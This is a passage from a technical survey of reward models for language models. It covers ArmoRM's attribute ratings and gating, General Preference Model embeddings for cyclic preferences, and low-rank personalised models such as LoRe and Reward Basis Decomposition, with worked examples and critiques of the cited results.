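The researchers began with linear probing, which means they froze the network and trained only a linear layer on top of it. This layer predicts 19 ratings, or objectives, from the last hidden state. The ratings came from eight datasets. Five objectives came from the original HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback and five from a dataset about code. Another three measure overall quality, and one measures safety. The researchers rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1. They kept HelpSteer's helpfulness and UltraFeedback's helpfulness as separate objectives because people rated the first and GPT-4 rated the second, using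 different criteria.

No response has all 19 ratings, so the loss for each response includes only the ratings it has. Because the backbone is frozen and each output has its own weights, the total loss splits into 19 independent linear regressions, which a standard solver could fit on an ordinary processor. Learning to predict verbosity therefore cannot improve the prediction of correctness, whereas it might if the backbone were also being trained.

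Most of the 19 predictions rose with verbosity, so the next step was a correction:

corrected ratingᵢ = predicted ratingᵢ − λᵢ × predicted verbosity

Each λᵢ was chosen so that the corrected rating had no rank correlation with predicted verbosity on UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.3 for helpfulness. A response rated 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.90 for verbosity drops to a corrected helpfulness of 0.53, while one rated 0.75 and 0.30 drops only to 0.66 and moves ahead. Because the correction removes the correlation only across the reference data as a whole, it may still penalise useful detail on some prompts and leave a preference for length on others.

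The last part is the gate, a small network with three hidden layers. It takes the backbone's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings. The gate can thus put most of the weight on safety for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer, and on the objectives related to helpfulness for a mathematics problem. The correction for verbosity comes first because the gate cannot assign negative weights, so it could not subtract verbosity by itself.

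The researchers trained the gate on ten pairwise datasets with the Bradley-Terry loss, multiplying the score gap by a learned factor β that started at 100. The factor must be large because the scores are close together. A gap of 0.05 would give a predicted probability of only 0.51 without the factor, but 0.99 when β is 100. Training ArmoRM therefore requires ratings for the objectives and pairwise labels for their weights.

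On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. Both scores are averages that include an optional fifth section of older test sets at half weight. Accuracy rose from 65.1 to 76.8 per cent on harder chat and from 86.4 to 97.3 per cent on reasoning, but fell from 99.4 to 96.9 per cent on ordinary chat. The overall gain shows that the frozen hidden states contained useful information that the original head did not use. Wang, Xiong and colleagues compared only the complete system with the original model, so their results do not separate the effects of the ratings, the gate and the additional preference data.

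### What a weighted sum can represent

With fixed weights a₁ to aₖ, the score of an attribute model is

Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢ · f(x, y) + bᵢ) = (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ) · f(x, y) + Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ

The right-hand side is an ordinary scalar head with weight vector v = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ and constant Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ. A developer could add up the five weighted vectors of a HelpSteer2 model, replace the five-output head with the result and get the same scores. A scalar model with the same backbone can therefore represent every ranking that a fixed-weight attribute model can, so any advantage of the attribute model must come from training.

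Training on ratings can change the resulting reward model in two ways. If the backbone is trainable, it may learn better hidden states from ratings than from pairwise labels. If the backbone is frozen, the ratings narrow the choice of v. A scalar head on Llama 3 8B has 4,096 weights to fit to the pairwise labels, whereas a fixed combination of 19 objectives has 19. The 19-weight head can't fit those labels better than the best 4,096-weight head, but it may overfit less when labels are few.

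A gate replaces each aᵢ with gᵢ(x), which depends on the prompt x but not on the response. The combined vector is then

v(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x)wᵢ

ArmoRM's verbosity correction only subtracts multiples of one output from the others, so it does not change this form. The gate in effect gives each prompt its own scalar head, and no single head on a frozen backbone can reproduce them all. But a scalar model with a trainable backbone can also learn to apply different standards to different prompts, because its last hidden state depends on both the prompt and the response.

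For any given prompt, a model with a gate still uses the same v(x) to give each response a single number, so it cannot represent intransitive preferences, just like an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The ratings themselves can contain a cycle that scalarisation removes. Suppose three responses have these ratings on three attributes:

| Response | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
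| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A judge who picks whichever response is better on more attributes will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Equal weights give all three a total of 6. Other weights can break the tie, but no weights can reproduce the judge's cycle of preferences.

### Readable scores, adjustable weights and the objections

The main practical benefit of attribute models is that their scores have a defined meaning. On HelpSteer2's scale, a helpfulness of 3 means that the response is mostly helpful with some room for improvement, so a developer can discard training examples that score below 3. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues recommend attribute models for this kind of filtering. Their best Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, gave RewardBench responses scores between −33.5 and 2.65, a range with no obvious threshold. Separate ratings also let a developer check why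 a long wrong answer won, since either the model may have overrated its correctness or the weights may have favoured its length.

An output named after a quality may not measure only that quality. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined the internals of ArmoRM and of a scalar model, Skywork-Reward, on about 695 RewardBench pairs each. For each of four qualities, Nadaf listed the ten network components that contributed most to the score. The lists for different qualities overlapped by 0.82 to 1.00 in the scalar model, where 1 means identical lists, and by 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM, which suggests that ArmoRM's processing is more specialised. However, ArmoRM's internal directions for the four qualities still pointed partly the same way, with cosine similarities from 0.34 to 0.95. A component's measured contribution also did not predict what happened when Nadaf altered it, so the overlaps are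 weak evidence about which components determine each rating.

Developers can also change the weights without retraining the model. A tutoring service could raise the weight on verbosity, and a search tool could lower it. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) similarly uses different combinations of HelpSteer2's attributes as targets and tests how well models can adjust to each. These adjustments are limited to attributes that somebody has chosen and rated. HelpSteer2's five attributes don't include humour, for instance, so changing their weights can favour humour only to the extent that it affects the existing ratings.

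One objection is that correlated attributes add little. Correctness has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so it accounts for about 89 per cent of the variance in helpfulness, and some of the remainder is noise. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained the same backbone on helpfulness alone, it scored slightly higher on RewardBench than with all five attributes (93.0 against 92.4). Defenders of attribute models can reply that verbosity is almost uncorrelated with helpfulness and gives developers something separate to adjust. The extra ratings also help explain a score, even if they do not make it more accurate. But for a developer who wants only the best ranking, the RewardBench result gives no reason to pay for five ratings instead of one.

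Another objection is that the weights are arbitrary. Searching for weights on validation pairs, or training a gate to set them, partly answers this because the weights then depend on preference data. But the validation set that Ahrabian and colleagues used has only 352 pairs, so one percentage point of accuracy is three or four pairs, and many different weightings may do almost equally well. Correlation between attributes makes the individual weights even harder to interpret. If helpfulness and correctness nearly always rise and fall together, shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the ranking, so a larger weight on correctness does not prove that users care more about it.

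For policy training, Wang, Dong and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but dropped complexity and verbosity, because this combination best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench prompts. Choosing weights on a benchmark makes a model's score on that benchmark a less independent test. Weights learned from pooled preferences average over people with different tastes, as a scalar model does, unless developers fit them separately for each group or user.

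The most practical objection to attribute models is that ratings are scarce. Cui and colleagues collect ratings from AI judges, which risks passing on the judges' biases. ArmoRM combines existing datasets and ignores the missing ratings, but it then has to treat similar attributes from different sources as separate objectives. Careful filtering can also make a small dataset more useful. The 70-billion-parameter model that Wang, Dong and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 outscored versions trained on larger sets of pairwise labels. Developers can also train a rating head and a preference head on one backbone, so that plentiful pairwise labels make up for scarce ratings.

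## Preference embeddings, which compare responses as vectors

Unlike scalar reward models and attribute models with weighted ratings, preference embedding models can represent a cycle of preferences, because they score only pairs of responses, using a vector for each response. The main example is the General Preference Model (GPM), which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*.

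### A cycle on a circle

The smallest GPM gives each response two numbers. The vector they form always has length 1, so it is a point on a circle, and only its angle can vary. The pair score is

s(A, B) = sin(angle of A − angle of B)

and the predicted probability that a judge prefers A to B is sigmoid(s). A is the favourite if it is less than 180 degrees ahead of B, counting anticlockwise, and its advantage is greatest at 90 degrees. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities always sum to 1.

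Suppose that A is at 240 degrees, B at 120 and C at 0.

| Pair | Angle difference | Pair score | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 120° | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| B against C | 120° | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| C against A | −240°, the same as 120° | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next 70 per cent of the time. The best a Bradley-Terry model can do is give all three the same score, for an average loss of 0.69. Arranging the responses as vectors around a circle reduces the loss to 0.61, the lowest possible with these labels.

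### The full model and its loss

The full model gives each response 2k numbers, which form k pairs. Each pair is a point in its own plane, and the model compares two responses separately in each plane. Zhang and colleagues tested models with one to four planes.

The backbone processes the prompt and one response, and a head turns the last hidden state into the 2k numbers. The model then rescales the whole vector to length 1. Suppose that in plane l response A has coordinates (a, b) and response B has (c, d). A fixed operator rotates B's point by 90 degrees, which turns (c, d) into (−d, c), and the model takes the dot product with A's point:

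sₗ(A, B) = bc − ad

This equals the sine of the angle difference multiplied by the two points' distances from the centre of the plane. With one plane both distances are 1, which gives the formula for the circle. The final score is a weighted sum over the planes:

s(A, B) = Σₗ λₗ(x) sₗ(A, B)

The weights λₗ(x) are non-negative and come from a gate whose only input is the prompt x. Like ArmoRM's gate, it can emphasise different comparisons for different prompts. Adding the gate made little difference in eight tests with unit-length vectors, where it changed the RewardBench average by between −0.1 and +1.3 points.

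The rotation has no learned weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that keeping it fixed gives up very little, because any operator that makes the score skew-symmetric and preserves vector length is the same set of 90-degree rotations, expressed in different axes.

Training needs only pairwise labels, and the loss closely resembles the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(s(chosen, rejected) / τ)

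If the dataset records what share of judges preferred each response, the loss weights the two possible outcomes by those shares. Zhang and colleagues used validation data to set the constant τ to 0.1. With weights of 1, no pair score can exceed 1, so without τ the model could never predict a preference stronger than 73 per cent. Dividing the score by 0.1 raises that limit above 99.99 per cent. It also pushes every predicted preference in the cycle above close to 100 per cent, so the gate would have to lower the plane's weight to about 0.1 for the model to predict 70 per cent.

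Because of the bound, training a one-plane GPM with a fixed weight stops separating an easy pair once the chosen response is 90 degrees ahead. Moving it further would raise the loss, whereas in a Bradley-Terry model a wider gap always lowers the loss.

### How Bradley-Terry fits in

If vectors may have any length, Bradley-Terry is a special case of GPM with k = 1. Hold the second coordinate constant at −1 and let the first be an ordinary score r, so that each response has the vector (r, −1). The pair score is then

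s(A, B) = (−1) × r(B) − r(A) × (−1) = r(A) − r(B)

Zhang and colleagues use a positive constant instead, because their definition rotates in the opposite direction. Only the sign changes.

GPM's vectors have length 1, however, and fixing the second coordinate of a point on a circle leaves only two possible values for the first. A unit-length model can still approximate Bradley-Terry by keeping responses on a short arc, where the sine of an angle is almost equal to the angle in radians. With τ at 0.1, responses at 0.2, 0.1 and 0 radians have log-odds of 1.00 for each neighbouring pair and 1.99 for the outer pair, compared with 1 and 2 under Bradley-Terry. A developer can make the match as close as they like by using a smaller τ or a larger weight.

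On a wider arc, the model departs from Bradley-Terry even without a cycle. If A, B and C are at 120, 60 and 0 degrees, all three pair scores are 0.87. These scores consistently rank A above B and B above C, but under Bradley-Terry the score of A against C would have to be the sum of the other two, 1.73. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) draw the same distinction in *On the Limitations of Elo*, where they describe real-world games as transitive but not additive.

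A unit-length model with k = 1 is therefore already more general than Bradley-Terry. Several papers are unclear about this. The results tables in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* label the Bradley-Terry model as GPM with an embedding dimension of 1, although GPM's dimension is always even. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, treat k = 1 as equivalent to a scalar reward. Averaging a response's pair scores over a group produces one number per response, but the underlying model can still represent cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) say in one passage of *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that cycles are possible for any k, and in another that they require more than two dimensions.

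### What the vectors can represent

Zhang and colleagues proved that GPM can reproduce any table of pairwise scores among K responses, provided the table is skew-symmetric. Their proof constructs the vectors using K planes, one for each response. Response i has a first coordinate of 1 in its own plane and 0 in all the others. Its second coordinate in each plane is half the corresponding entry in its row of the table. When the model compares responses i and j, only their two planes contribute, and each contributes half of the required score. Another construction needs only half as many planes as there are responses.

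The theorem applies to a finite table, and it allows vectors of any length and more planes as the table grows. A trained GPM has to cover every response a policy might write with a few planes, and its network has to learn the vectors from limited data. The theorem therefore rules out a structural obstacle like the one in Bradley-Terry, but it doesn't guarantee that a four-plane model will fit real preferences.

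Using only a few planes limits which preferences can be represented. Huang and colleagues proved that with one plane, no response can beat every member of a cycle. To beat A, B and C in the example, a fourth response D would have to be less than 180 degrees ahead of all three. A, B and C would then lie in one half of the circle and could not form a cycle. This limit is serious because three flawed answers might well form a cycle while a fourth is better than all of them.

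Two planes are enough to fix this. A, B and C keep their angles in the first plane, at a distance of 0.71 from the centre, and share a single point in the second plane, also 0.71 from the centre. Their scores against each other come only from the first plane and fall to 0.43, but the cycle remains. D lies entirely in the second plane, 90 degrees ahead of the shared point, and beats each of the others with a score of 0.71.

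Huang and colleagues also argue that for any fixed number of planes, some cycle cannot be represented together with a dominant response. Their proof of this is less convincing, because it fixes the vectors of the cycle's members in advance, with the same angles in every plane. With two or more planes, the arrangement just described would represent both the same cycle and D.

Their remedy, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), adds an ordinary scalar score to GPM's comparison:

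s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + GPM's pair score

A dominant response then needs only a high enough r. Huang and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. HRC and a two-plane GPM first climbed from 50 to about 75 per cent accuracy, the level a model reaches by recognising the dominant response and guessing within the cycle. Both then learned the cycle, but HRC finished the first stage faster and ended up more accurate. A one-plane GPM failed to learn the cycle.

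### The cost of comparing K responses

Pair preference models such as PairRM could represent cycles before GPM. They process the prompt and both responses as one text and predict the winner. Comparing every pair among K responses this way takes K(K − 1)/2 passes through the network. GPM takes only K passes, one per response, and then computes each pair's score with a few multiplications. With 64 responses per prompt, as in the original GRPO experiments, GPM takes 64 passes instead of 2,016.

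The order of the two responses also affects a pair model's prediction. Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the order during training reduces this effect but does not remove it. Running every pair in both orders would cancel it but would take 4,032 passes. GPM avoids this problem because its formula is skew-symmetric.

A pair model can compare two responses word by word, which should help with cases like the two answers about Schrödinger's cat. GPM gives up this ability because it has to compress each response into a few numbers before comparing them, just as a scalar model has to compress each response into one.

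### From Fishburn's utility theory to GPM

The mathematics is decades older than language models. Standard utility theory gives every option a number, which rules out cyclic preferences. Peter Fishburn developed an alternative in *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982). It replaces the utility of a single option with a function φ of two options, and a person prefers p to q when φ(p, q) is positive. The function is skew-symmetric, so φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), and bilinear, which *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* defines as linear in each argument separately. According to *SSB utility theory* (1984), Fishburn's alternative keeps much of the structure of expected utility but drops the axioms of transitivity and independence.

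Fishburn's options are lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, which suits language models because a policy is a lottery over responses. In the cycle of A, B and C, no single response is best, but a policy that writes each of them a third of the time has an average pair score of zero against any of the three. Zhang and colleagues use the term "von Neumann winner" for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Such a policy always exists, even when there is no best response.

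The rotations came from the study of games. Elo, the rating system used in chess, predicts results with the same formula as Bradley-Terry. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) showed that Elo can match a table of win probabilities only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. The paper extended Elo by giving each player a vector of 2k numbers alongside the rating. In the version in *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (2022), the log-odds are the difference in ratings plus a comparison of the two vectors, which uses the same 90-degree rotations as GPM.

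GPM drops the separate rating, as Bertrand and colleagues had already done for games. Its main new step is to compute the vectors with a language model, so it can produce a vector for a response that nobody has compared with another, whereas a player's vector comes from that player's own results. HRC restores the rating, so it amounts to the 2018 model with a language model added.

A model that splits preferences into a rating and a cyclic part can need the cyclic part even when the preferences contain no cycle. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) points out that transitivity depends only on who beats whom, not on the size of the scores. Take responses A, B and C at 120, 60 and 0 degrees, where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all with a score of 0.87. Rating each response by its average score gives 0.58, 0 and −0.58. The differences between these ratings predict scores of 0.58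 for A over B, 0.58 for B over C and 1.15 for A over C. The remaining 0.29 is a cyclic component that favors A over B, B over C and C over A.

### The cyclic-preference test

Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on four small datasets of cyclic preferences, each with 216 to 363 examples. On each dataset, they trained a GPM and a Bradley-Terry model, both built on Gemma-2B, for 50 passes through the data.

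| Attributes in the cycle | Bradley-Terry accuracy (%) | GPM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4 | 100 |
| Instruction-following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6 | 100 |
| Instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0 | 100 |
| Instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9 | 100 |

A scalar model can reach at most 66.7 per cent on complete cycles, because a fixed ranking can get only two thirds of a cycle's pairs right. That makes 50 per cent the wrong yardstick for three of the four datasets, although the abstract of *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* likens the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing. Three of the Bradley-Terry models came within about five points of the ceiling. The fourth did no better than chance, which is unsurprising because the Bradley-Terry loss favours equal scores on a cycle. No scalar model could close the 33 points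 of GPM's lead between 66.7 and 100 per cent.

GPM was trained and tested on the same datasets, although on different pairs. The result shows that GPM can fit cycles in practice as well as in theory when trained on a few hundred examples for 50 passes. It gives little indication of whether GPM would recognise a cycle on a new prompt.

Zhang and colleagues constructed the cycles artificially from UltraFeedback's attribute ratings, switching attributes from one pair to the next. In their example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. On honesty alone, the ranking is C, A, B, and any fixed weighting of the two attributes would also give a consistent ranking. No human or model judged that A was better overall than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The researchers also kept only sets of responses that could form a cycle, so the datasets can't be used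 to estimate how common cycles are.

Zhang and colleagues give two more examples from UltraFeedback to show that cycles can occur even when the criteria stay the same. The first is a question about the history of an arts centre in Mississippi. The last column, an average of the four ratings, is not part of their analysis.

| Response | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Average |
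|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.50 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.25 |

In the first example, A supposedly beats B because it is more accurate, "some evaluators" prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and "others" prefer C to A because C is thorough. Both the reason and the evaluators change from pair to pair. The average ratings give the order C, A, B, and B's truthfulness rating is actually higher than A's. In the second example, about a school cooking competition, B and C tie with an average of 4.5 and A is last with 4.0, yet the supposed cycle has A beating B. Both examples describe disagreement between evaluators rather than a cycle in any one person's preferences.

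### Do real preferences form cycles?

Psychologists have studied intransitive choices since at least Amos Tversky's work in 1969, so cycles in human judgement are plausible. For language model responses, the more direct evidence concerns AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, tests whether judges that prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. GPT-4o violated this rule in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3 per cent. Choosing at random between each pair would violate it in at least a quarter of cases. Some of the judges' violations could be noise on answers of nearly equal quality. Repeating the same comparisons would help to separate stable cycles from chance.

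*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model's repeated choices can come from several competing orderings, and that pooling these choices can create a stable cycle even though each ordering is transitive. A model that represents the separate orderings can recover them from the pooled data. GPM would fit the pooled cycle correctly but would not reveal the orderings behind it. A developer who knew the orderings could serve each one separately if they belong to different users or contexts.

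Training data may contain few cycles, because a prompt with only one labelled pair cannot produce one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which curates a much larger preference dataset, acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive, but it treats cycles as inconsistencies to find and correct or down-weight. It leaves training an intransitive model on the data to future work.

A result from Huang and colleagues hints at what a model learns from ordinary preference data. Their theory requires the vectors in HRC's cyclic part to average to zero, as they would if spread evenly around the circle. After training on about 80,000 Skywork pairs, the average was roughly (0.13, −0.51), more than halfway from the centre to the edge, so the vectors had bunched on one side. Huang and colleagues concede that the cyclic part may be capturing some of the transitive ranking. The average covers many prompts,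 so cycles on particular prompts remain possible.

GPM also beats Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, but each prompt in that benchmark has one chosen and one rejected response, so GPM's ability to represent cycles cannot directly explain the gain.

### Do the coordinates find helpfulness or safety unaided?

Attribute models need somebody to choose and rate each quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM can do without this, because each plane can automatically capture a different aspect of preference, such as helpfulness, correctness or style. They do not test the suggestion. Umer and colleagues report that the planes in a three-plane model trained on Skywork data roughly separate helpfulness from verbosity, factual accuracy from fluency, and safety from directness, but they give no measurements to support these labels. The claim is important to their method, which normalises each plane's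 comparisons separately and then combines them into a single advantage for training the policy.

Training may not produce planes that each represent a single criterion. Suppose a two-plane model with equal weights compares helpfulness in one plane and safety in the other. If each response's two points are replaced by their sum and their difference, both divided by √2, each new plane mixes helpfulness and safety. Every vector still has length 1 and every pair score is unchanged, so the loss is unchanged too. Training on the labels therefore does not favor the readable planes over the mixed ones. With more planes, there are more ways to mix them.

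A gate can break this tie, because mixing planes that have different weights generally changes the scores. If safety matters only on some prompts, for example, the gate can turn a separate safety plane on for those prompts and off for the rest. But Umer and colleagues disabled the gate and gave all three planes a weight of 1, so any separation between the planes would have to come from the model's initial parameters or the optimiser rather than from the preference data.

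A researcher could use attribute ratings to test directly what GPM's planes represent. For pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, they would compute each plane's score and check whether it tracks the difference in one rating, such as correctness, and not the others. Repeating this with several training runs would show whether the same planes reappear. Until someone runs these tests, names such as "safety" for the planes are guesses. The names of an attribute model's outputs have more support, because the model is trained on ratings of each attribute.

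## Low-rank models, with shared reward directions and different users

A preference embedding model predicts the same probability for a pair of responses no matter who is judging. Low-rank reward models instead give each user a separate reward function built from a few shared directions, so a new user should need only a handful of labels.

### One scalar reward per user

A frozen backbone turns each prompt and response into an embedding e(x, y) of d numbers. The reward for user u is

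r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

V is a d × K matrix whose columns are the shared reward directions, and w_u holds K weights for user u. Multiplying the embedding by V gives K scores for the response, and the user's weights combine them into one number. Training needs pairwise labels tagged with the user who gave them. Each label contributes the usual Bradley-Terry loss, calculated with that user's reward.

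With d = 4,096, K = 8 and 1,000 users, the model has about 41,000 weights, compared with 4.1 million if each user had a separate head. To add a user, a developer keeps V fixed and fits eight numbers. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, which describes a similar method, reports fitting a new user's weights from about ten responses.

The product V w_u is a single vector of length d, so each user has an ordinary scalar head and cannot have intransitive preferences, although the population can. Suppose K = 2 and the two directions score response A at (0, 2), B at (−1, −1) and C at (1, −1).

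| User's weights | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 | A, B, C |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | 2 | 0 | B, C, A |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 1 | C, A, B |

These rankings form a majority cycle when pooled. A low-rank model keeps the three rankings separate, which the General Preference Model would not, and leaves the developer to decide how to combine them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a vote, in which a "jury" of user-specific reward models ranks the candidate responses and a voting rule picks the winner.

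### LoRe and opposite tastes

Low-Rank Reward Modeling (*LoRe*; Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so a user's reward is a weighted average of the shared directions.

With one reward direction (K = 1), the only permitted weight is 1, so every user has the same reward. LoRe then cannot represent both a physics teacher who prefers a one-sentence answer and a newcomer who prefers a full paragraph, and it averages their tastes as an ordinary scalar model does. If weights could be negative, the teacher could have a weight of 1 and the newcomer −1, and a single direction would represent both.

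LoRe can represent the teacher and the newcomer with two directions, v and −v. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) give the teacher a reward direction of 0.8v, and weights of (0.1, 0.9) give the newcomer −0.8v. More generally, LoRe needs at most K + 1 directions to reproduce any finite set of users that a model with signed weights can represent with K, since a large enough simplex with K + 1 corners (a triangle when K is 2) encloses any finite set of points in K dimensions. Freedman uses LoRe but removes its ban on negative weights, so that some users can penalise what others reward.

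### A shared term and a deviation for each user

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, also allow negative weights, and they split each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

All users share the population term w̄, and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. Suppose one direction of a Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) model measures correctness and the other measures detail. A correct sentence then scores (1, 0), and a correct paragraph scores (1, 1).

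| | Weights | Reward for the sentence | Reward for the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, w̄ | (1, 0.2) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Teacher, w̄ + (0, −0.8) | (1, −0.6) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Newcomer, w̄ + (0, 0.6) | (1, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The labels alone do not determine this split. Adding 0.5 to a population weight and subtracting 0.5 from every user's deviation would change no prediction. RBD settles the matter by adding two penalties to the average Bradley-Terry loss:

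λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ × average of ‖V δ_u‖² over users

In the tuned model, λ_pop is 0.01 and λ_δ is 10, so the penalty for storing a preference that most users share is much smaller in w̄ than in everyone's deviations. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves one scalar reward model for the whole population, and any loss of accuracy measures how much the per-user terms were contributing.

Statisticians call this combination of a shared effect and individual deviations a "mixed-effects model". *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies the same split to image generation, with a Gaussian prior that keeps the deviations small.

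### What the labels identify

Even with the penalties, an individual column of V has no fixed meaning. Suppose a user has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on directions v₁ and v₂. Replace the directions with v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, and the weights with 0.5 and 0.3. The user's reward direction is unchanged:

0.5(v₁ + v₂) + 0.3(v₁ − v₂) = 0.8v₁ + 0.2v₂

For any invertible K × K matrix R, replacing V with VR and each w_u with R⁻¹w_u leaves every user's reward unchanged, because (VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = V w_u. The penalties also stay the same, since they depend only on V w̄ and V δ_u. The labels can therefore identify each user's reward but not the separate directions behind it. A researcher may name one column of V "safety", but the columns are an arbitrary choice of axes, as are the planes of the General Preference Model.

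LoRe's constraint does not fully prevent this ambiguity, which Eldagla and colleagues describe as a drawback of removing the constraint. If every user's weight on v₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, a developer can replace the two directions with 0.8v₁ + 0.2v₂ and 0.2v₁ + 0.8v₂. Every user still has non-negative weights that sum to one, and no reward changes.

A reward direction can also differ substantially between samples of annotators while its scores stay much the same. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 annotators into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.37, but their scores on held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, and they predicted the second half's choices almost equally well (67.0 and 67.2 per cent).

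The population direction V w̄ is also hard to name, although changing the axes does not affect it. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with concept vectors they built from contrasting texts written by a language model. When a different model wrote the texts for six of the concepts, the new vectors had an average cosine of only 0.67 with the old ones. For repetition the cosine was −0.25, so even the sign of the population direction's match with that concept can depend on which model wrote the texts.

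### Directions without user labels

Most preference datasets do not record who gave each label. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for useful directions without this information. To build their Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs), they take about 550,000 pairs and subtract each rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which these differences are largest. Each direction becomes a reward head, and the main experiments keep the first 100.

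To fit a new user, the method computes each head's Bradley-Terry loss on a few of the user's labelled pairs, then weights each head in proportion to exp(−loss). The weights are non-negative and sum to one, as in LoRe.

Luo and colleagues justify PCA by arguing that Bradley-Terry training leads to one of the same directions when score gaps are small. That argument has a sign error. They approximate 1 − sigmoid(z) as ½ + cz, and the argument works only if c is positive, but c is −¼. With the correct sign, and with the differences centred on zero as they assume, the only solution is a vector of zeros.

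PCA also does not depend on which response won. The method averages and analyses the matrix zzᵀ, which stays the same when swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns their difference z into −z. The directions therefore describe how paired responses differ, and information about preferences has to come from the backbone and the new user's labels.

The method still works well in experiments. Luo and colleagues tested it on five categories of context-specific preference, including humour and scientific rigour, and treated each category as a user with five labelled examples.

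| Reward heads on a frozen backbone | Gemma 2B accuracy (%) | Llama 3 8B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| Random heads, weighted for each category | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| DRM heads, weighted for each category | 90.0 | 93.1 |

The random row shows the better of two kinds of random head for each backbone. With Gemma, random directions gave 13.4 of the 18.6 points that DRMs gained over the single head, so most of the improvement came from choosing weights for each category. The test also provides little evidence about differences between people, because each "user" was a single criterion applied consistently.

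### RBD on artificial users

In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues tested whether RBD could recover individual tastes, first on artificial users whose tastes they knew. They created 60 users, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,200 responses to 60 prompts, and all users judged pairs from this pool. If each user had judged different responses, a model could have scored well just by recognising which user had judged them.

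RBD with one direction correctly predicted 89.0 per cent of held-out choices. LoRe predicted 50.9 per cent with one direction and 88.8 per cent with two, as expected from the algebra of v and −v. In one run, a single direction fitted to all users predicted only 52.2 per cent, so the task required personalisation.

The test was also easy in other ways, because the labels had no noise, the researchers left out near-ties, and each user's taste was a linear function of the same embeddings that RBD used. The success of a single direction also suggests that most of the planted disagreement was one-dimensional, despite the ten concepts. Even so, in a related test, the directions that RBD recovered matched the wrong user about half the time.

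### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, largely on prompts about values. Community Alignment covers 15,000 people in five countries. Both datasets record who gave each label. Eldagla and colleagues used data from 1,029 people in PRISM, with a median of 15 held-out pairs each, and 200 English-language annotators in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. They took embeddings from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model, and used its original head as the baseline.

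On Community Alignment, the original head was 64.0 per cent accurate, and RBD was 3.0 percentage points more accurate. The shared direction accounted for the whole gain, since setting every user's deviation from it to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. On both datasets, a user's own direction predicted that user's choices no better than a randomly chosen user's did.

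The researchers checked whether the penalty on deviations had suppressed real differences. Varying λ_δ from 0 to 16 did not change the result, though λ_δ = 0 is a weak check because, without a penalty, the deviations can absorb shared preferences. Limiting the test to the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250, did not help either.

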